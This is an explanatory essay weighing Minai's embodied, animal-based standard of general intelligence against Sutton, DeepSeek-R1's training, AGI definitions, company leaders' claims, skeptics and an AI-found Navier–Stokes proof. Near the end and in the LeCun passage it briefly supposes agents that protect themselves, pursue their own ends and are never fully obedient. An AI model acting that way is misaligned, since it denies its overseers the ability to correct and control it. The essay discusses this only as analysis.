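Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that during 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge. Chess researchers had tried to encode what good players understand, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition statistical methods beat methods built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

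Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but he argues that progress then levels off while computation keeps getting cheaper. He thinks researchers should build in only the methods that let a system make its own discoveries, above all search and learning.

Minai replied in 2025 that intelligence cannot be separated from the agent's form. A general learning method always operates in a particular agent, whose senses, limbs and internal organization determine what it can learn and how easily. Sutton's examples do not test this, because a system can win at chess or transcribe speech without having to look after itself in an open world.

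Evolution, however, produced the animal forms that Minai admires through an immense search with no designer, much as Sutton would recommend. Minai wants engineers to skip that search and start with a simple but complete agent, with modules like those seen in animals. The agent would learn, and engineers would then make it more complex by duplicating or splitting parts. Sutton would probably count copying the brain's organization in this way as building in human discoveries. Sutton's approach has the better record so far, since Minai's proposal has not yet produced a system to rival those made by scaling up general methods.

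The two men agree more about LLMs. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people is unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important fields, and that human data in mathematics, coding and science is running out. They want agents to learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. They warn that an agent without contact with reality will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". In a talk reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton illustrated the point with a video of a baby crawling around and examining toys.

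But their idea of experience is broader than Minai's. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system with nothing like a body. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program. They would also let users shape an agent's rewards, for instance by asking it to improve their fitness, whereas Minai thinks the goals must come from the agent. And they believe current technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation.

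### How reasoning models learned to reason

Reasoning models are LLMs that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Minai says they rely on symbolic search, an explicit procedure that explores possible steps and picks among them. If so, less of their success would come from learning in a neural network.

The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a different method. For each problem, its researchers had a model write 16 solutions, and simple rules scored the final answers. The training algorithm then compared each solution's reward *r*ᵢ with the rest of the group:

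*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

Nobody showed this first version, R1-Zero, how to reason through the problems. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. The researchers had also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones, but abandoned it. One reason, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), was that the model meant to guide the search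 was hard to train.

Minai's claim is therefore wrong for R1, although a model that tries one approach in words and then backtracks is searching in a looser sense. Tree search can still help. *DeepSearch* (2025) added it to the training of a small model, which set a record for its size on mathematics tests with 5.7 times fewer hours of computing.

### Learning after training

R1 learned from the results of its own attempts, but only during training. One of Minai's stronger points is still that large language models don't learn while in use. Developers often work around this by saving notes about a user and adding them to later prompts, which lets a chatbot recall someone's allergy without changing its weights. This is useful, but it is more like recording information than practicing a skill.

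Other methods do change the weights. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own study material about a new passage and then learn from it. Its accuracy on questions about passages it could no longer see rose from about 33 to 47 percent. But as it studied more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is a major obstacle to continual learning, in which a system keeps gaining knowledge and skills while in use.

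Minai also thought that software was close to self-enhancement, and work by Zweiger and colleagues gives limited support to this view. Their model wrote its own training material and improved by training on it. But the researchers chose the passages and the measure of success, so the model was not yet an agent enhancing itself for its own purposes.

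## Minai's standard and the claims that AGI is here or near

People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived are often using different tests. One test is performance across many tasks, judged by results such as exam scores, scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and finished work. Current models do best on this test. They outperform most people at so many things that someone who uses this test can reasonably say AGI is here.

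Under another test, a system must have the full range of human cognitive abilities, including basic ones such as remembering what happened last week. Great skill at mathematics can't make up for a missing ability. Current models don't pass, but they get closer each year.

Minai uses natural intelligence as his test. He looks for an agent that copes with its surroundings on its own behalf, with perception, motives and action that all belong to one creature. Current models fail this test, but a leopard passes it, although it would do badly on the other two.

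### Was there a consensus in 2023?

In his April 2023 essay, Minai wrote that AI researchers were close to agreeing that ChatGPT was not intelligent. Twelve days earlier, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft had published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). They had early access to GPT-4 and concluded that one could reasonably view it as an early, still incomplete version of AGI.

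Because GPT-4's training data might have included the standard benchmarks, Bubeck and colleagues invented new tasks. They had it draw a unicorn by writing code in a language meant for technical diagrams, and the drawing was crude but recognizable. When they removed the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to restore it, GPT-4 put it on the head. It also worked out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, with the eggs in a three-by-three square on the book. These results are evidence of performance across unrelated tasks. Bubeck and colleagues also listed what GPT-4 lacked, including long-term memory, continual learning and some kinds of planning.

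Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, went further in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an October 2023 essay in the magazine Noema. Older AI systems did the one job they were trained for. The new models, they argued, could handle many topics, languages and kinds of task, including some their makers had not foreseen, and could learn new tasks from instructions. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose. They also suspected that some critics believed only living things could be intelligent. That suspicion could apply to Minai's 2023 paper, which reserves natural intelligence for animals, but not to his later definition, which allows virtual agents.

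The Noema essay came too late to show what researchers thought in April, and Bubeck and colleagues wrote about GPT-4, not the original ChatGPT. But paying ChatGPT users had been able to use GPT-4 since mid-March, and researchers had disagreed since before either piece appeared. In a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, 480 researchers in language technology split 51 to 49 percent on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) also described open disagreement over GPT-4, with many educated opinions between the extremes. Minai's claim would have been easier to defend if he had said that few researchers thought ChatGPT had human-level general intelligence.

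### The case that current models qualify

Four scholars at UC San Diego made the fullest recent case that AGI is already here in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science, philosophy and policy. They define general intelligence by breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). In Chen's summary, if individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do too.

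They weigh three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. The four think that LLMs have reached the first two tiers and that requiring the third would be unfair, since hardly any human reaches it.

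They answer the objection that LLMs have no bodies with the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was no less intelligent for it. The example works against anyone who thinks intelligence requires movement, but it doesn't work well against Minai. Hawking was 21 when doctors diagnosed his motor neuron disease, so he had spent two decades walking, reaching and handling objects, and he could still see, hear and feel afterward. His case shows that a person can lose most movement and keep their intelligence, but not that a mind could have developed without a body.

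The four scholars hold that autonomy adds nothing to a system's intelligence, though it makes responsible design more urgent. They have a point, since an accountant who does only what the boss asks is no less intelligent than one who takes the initiative. Minai could answer that even the obedient accountant decides when to eat, whom to trust and whether to quit. The four see intelligence as an ability that can serve anyone's goals, while Minai sees it as the way a creature pursues its own. No benchmark can settle this disagreement because it is about what the word "intelligence" should mean.

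### Levels and scores

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), they rate a system by how broad its abilities are and by how well it performs:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
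| Expert | At least as good as the top 10 percent of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1 percent |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper, assigns a general AI system a level only if it performs at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rated ChatGPT "emerging" and found no "competent" AGI. It puts autonomy on a separate scale, so a system could be rated superhuman in performance and still have none of the drives that Minai requires.

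In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score machines out of 10 on each of ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. A machine that proves theorems no human can prove therefore gets at most 10 points for mathematics.

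GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can mislead, since a system with 90 points and a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Minai also regards the lack of lasting learning as a basic defect. But Hendrycks and colleagues give no points for having a body or wanting anything, so a perfect score would not satisfy him.

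More recent results from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, are relevant to his claim that systems trained on data cope badly with the unfamiliar. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard testing program and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of the levels.

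That is quick learning from little experience, which Minai listed as a strength of animals and a weakness of AI. He can still point out that each game was designed to have a solution, unlike the problems an animal faces on the savanna. The lower score also suggests that performance depends heavily on continuous memory, which an animal has without a special testing program. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

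### What the leaders of AI companies expect

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Earlier in the year he had said three to five years. He uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on knowledge available by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

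Almost no human could pass this test, so it measures the best human creativity rather than ordinary ability. It would still provide some evidence about the role of the body. Einstein began working toward general relativity in 1907, when he realized that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight. He had published the underlying principle by 1911, so the system could read about it, but it would have to work out the rest of the theory without ever having felt weight.

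Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, uses a lower threshold. By "Minimal AGI" he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things that people can typically do, which doesn't include inventing general relativity. Digg reported in November 2026 that he provisionally put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 65% ("Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot"). Two months earlier, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026), he had called it premature to declare that AGI had arrived. Legg's and Hassabis's dates seem to differ by a year or so, but some of that difference may come from their definitions.

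OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. He told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", and said elsewhere, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

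OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI much more firmly, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman did not cite that definition. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived, and AGI Society noted that neither man had specified a definition or a test. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. His conclusion is fair to the launch slogan, but not to Legg or Hendrycks, who specify what would count as AGI.

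Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or by January 2028 at the latest. This is a prediction about performance. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow, but not pause, its releases of frontier models. The case for slowing releases doesn't depend on whether the models count as AGI.

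All five men have a commercial interest in these statements, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss what they say. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had expected too little. The leaders' record is a good reason to expect further gains in performance, but it has little bearing on Minai's main claim, since he never said that machines would stop getting better at tasks.

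### Other doubters

Of the well-known skeptics, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is the closest to Minai. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she argues that the abilities of LLMs are "jagged", meaning excellent on one problem and surprisingly poor on another that a person would consider similar. One example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, since size doesn't matter, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis.

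Like Minai, Mitchell connects such failures to what LLMs lack, including bodies, curiosity and a stake in the consequences of their actions. The kiwi problem is now weak support for this, because the Apple researchers tested models that are long out of date, and developers have fixed many errors of this kind without giving models a body. Mitchell's criticism of benchmarks has held up better. A model may have seen the answers in training, or may get them right for the wrong reasons, like the network that treated a ruler in a photograph as a sign of skin cancer.

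Mitchell wants AI researchers to adopt the careful control experiments that psychologists use with babies and animals. These would also help Minai, who has a list of features but no way to measure them. The two differ more in how they view LLMs. Mitchell takes seriously the proposal to think of them as a cultural technology, like a library or the printing press, rather than as individual minds. Minai expects that an LLM at the core of a larger agent could become an alien mind.

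The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, share Minai's suspicion of using humans as the standard for AGI. They point out that apes presumably have general intelligence too, and ask why apes aren't the standard. They also agree that a creature's abilities depend on its surroundings. It would be as unfair to blame a language model for failing in a desert without power as it would be for a dolphin to blame a human for failing in the deep sea.

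But Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw nearly the opposite conclusion from Minai. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. In their view, it comes in degrees, and no one can combine performance across all those goals and environments into a single score without making arbitrary choices. Minai similarly argues that there is always another task to add to the list, but he concludes that intelligence must be one integrated capacity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a capacity exists, even in people. They expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman insight with errors few humans would make, and they deny that such errors alone show a lack of general intelligence. If they are right, Minai can't infer much from an absurd mistake, nor can Brockman from a perfect score on one kind of test.

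Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has been blunter, calling LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. In 2022, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. LeCun proposes instead training networks on video to predict abstract features of what will happen next, rather than every pixel. An agent could then use the resulting world model to predict the results of possible actions and choose the best one.

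LeCun and Minai both take animals as the model and think an agent needs drives, but they disagree about how much it must learn by acting. LeCun expects a machine to learn most of its world model by watching. In 2025 his team at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories it had never seen. This suggests that an agent may need less experience of acting than Minai's account implies, at least for simple tasks such as picking up a cup. LeCun also wants engineers to build in the drives so that the machine stays under control, while Minai thinks that no generally intelligent agent will ever be completely obedient.

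### Navier–Stokes without a body

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For decades mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that infinite speeds can occur when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

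Minai had predicted something like this in "Deep Intelligence", which he submitted in 2022. He wrote that AI systems would become far better than humans at a wide range of "very specific, extremely complex problems", but would not gain the flexible intelligence of even fairly simple animals. Few critics of deep learning were so generous at the time, and the first half of the prediction has held up very well.

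The word "specific" has held up less well. A chess program is specific because it can only play chess. OpenAI's agents ran on a general model, and models of this type also write software, operate computers and hold conversations. Some caution is needed because the model that found the proof was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI later used to formalize and check it. As AGI Society points out, one can't credit a single system with the best results of several.

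The proof is a bigger problem for Goertzel, who held a similar view in 2023. He called LLMs "closed-scope" systems, limited to the kinds of task that people had already demonstrated on the internet. He argued that their scope only looked open because it was so much broader than any one person's. A solution to a problem that no human had solved is hard to fit within that limit, unless all of mathematics counts as one kind of task.

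In his 2023 paper, Minai rules out counting such a system as generally intelligent because he holds that only animals can have natural intelligence. His 2025 definition does not rule it out. The native environment of the proof-finding agents consists of files, programs and other agents. They used it productively, and their proof was creative by any ordinary meaning of the word. But the definition also requires a general intelligence to act without outside direction and cope with nearly everything its environment presents. OpenAI chose the problem and supplied the computers, and a single proof, however hard, shows how the agents handle only a small part of what can happen on a computer network.

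Suppose OpenAI gave the agents a drive to seek out interesting problems, and they pursued them for years, remembering what they learned and finding new machines when the old ones failed. Minai might say that the curiosity still belonged to OpenAI. But a leopard did not choose its hunger either; it got it from evolution. The difference seems to be that hunger serves the leopard's own interests. If so, an artificial agent would need something of its own to lose, and it could become generally intelligent by Minai's standard without getting any better at mathematics.

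That makes Minai's standard useful for judging danger, because an agent that protects itself and pursues its own ends is harder to control than an equally able system without such ends, and a mathematics score won't show the difference. But it also makes the standard a poor measure of what AI can do. The ChatGPT of 2022, which often got school arithmetic wrong, gets the same verdict as the system that solved Navier–Stokes.
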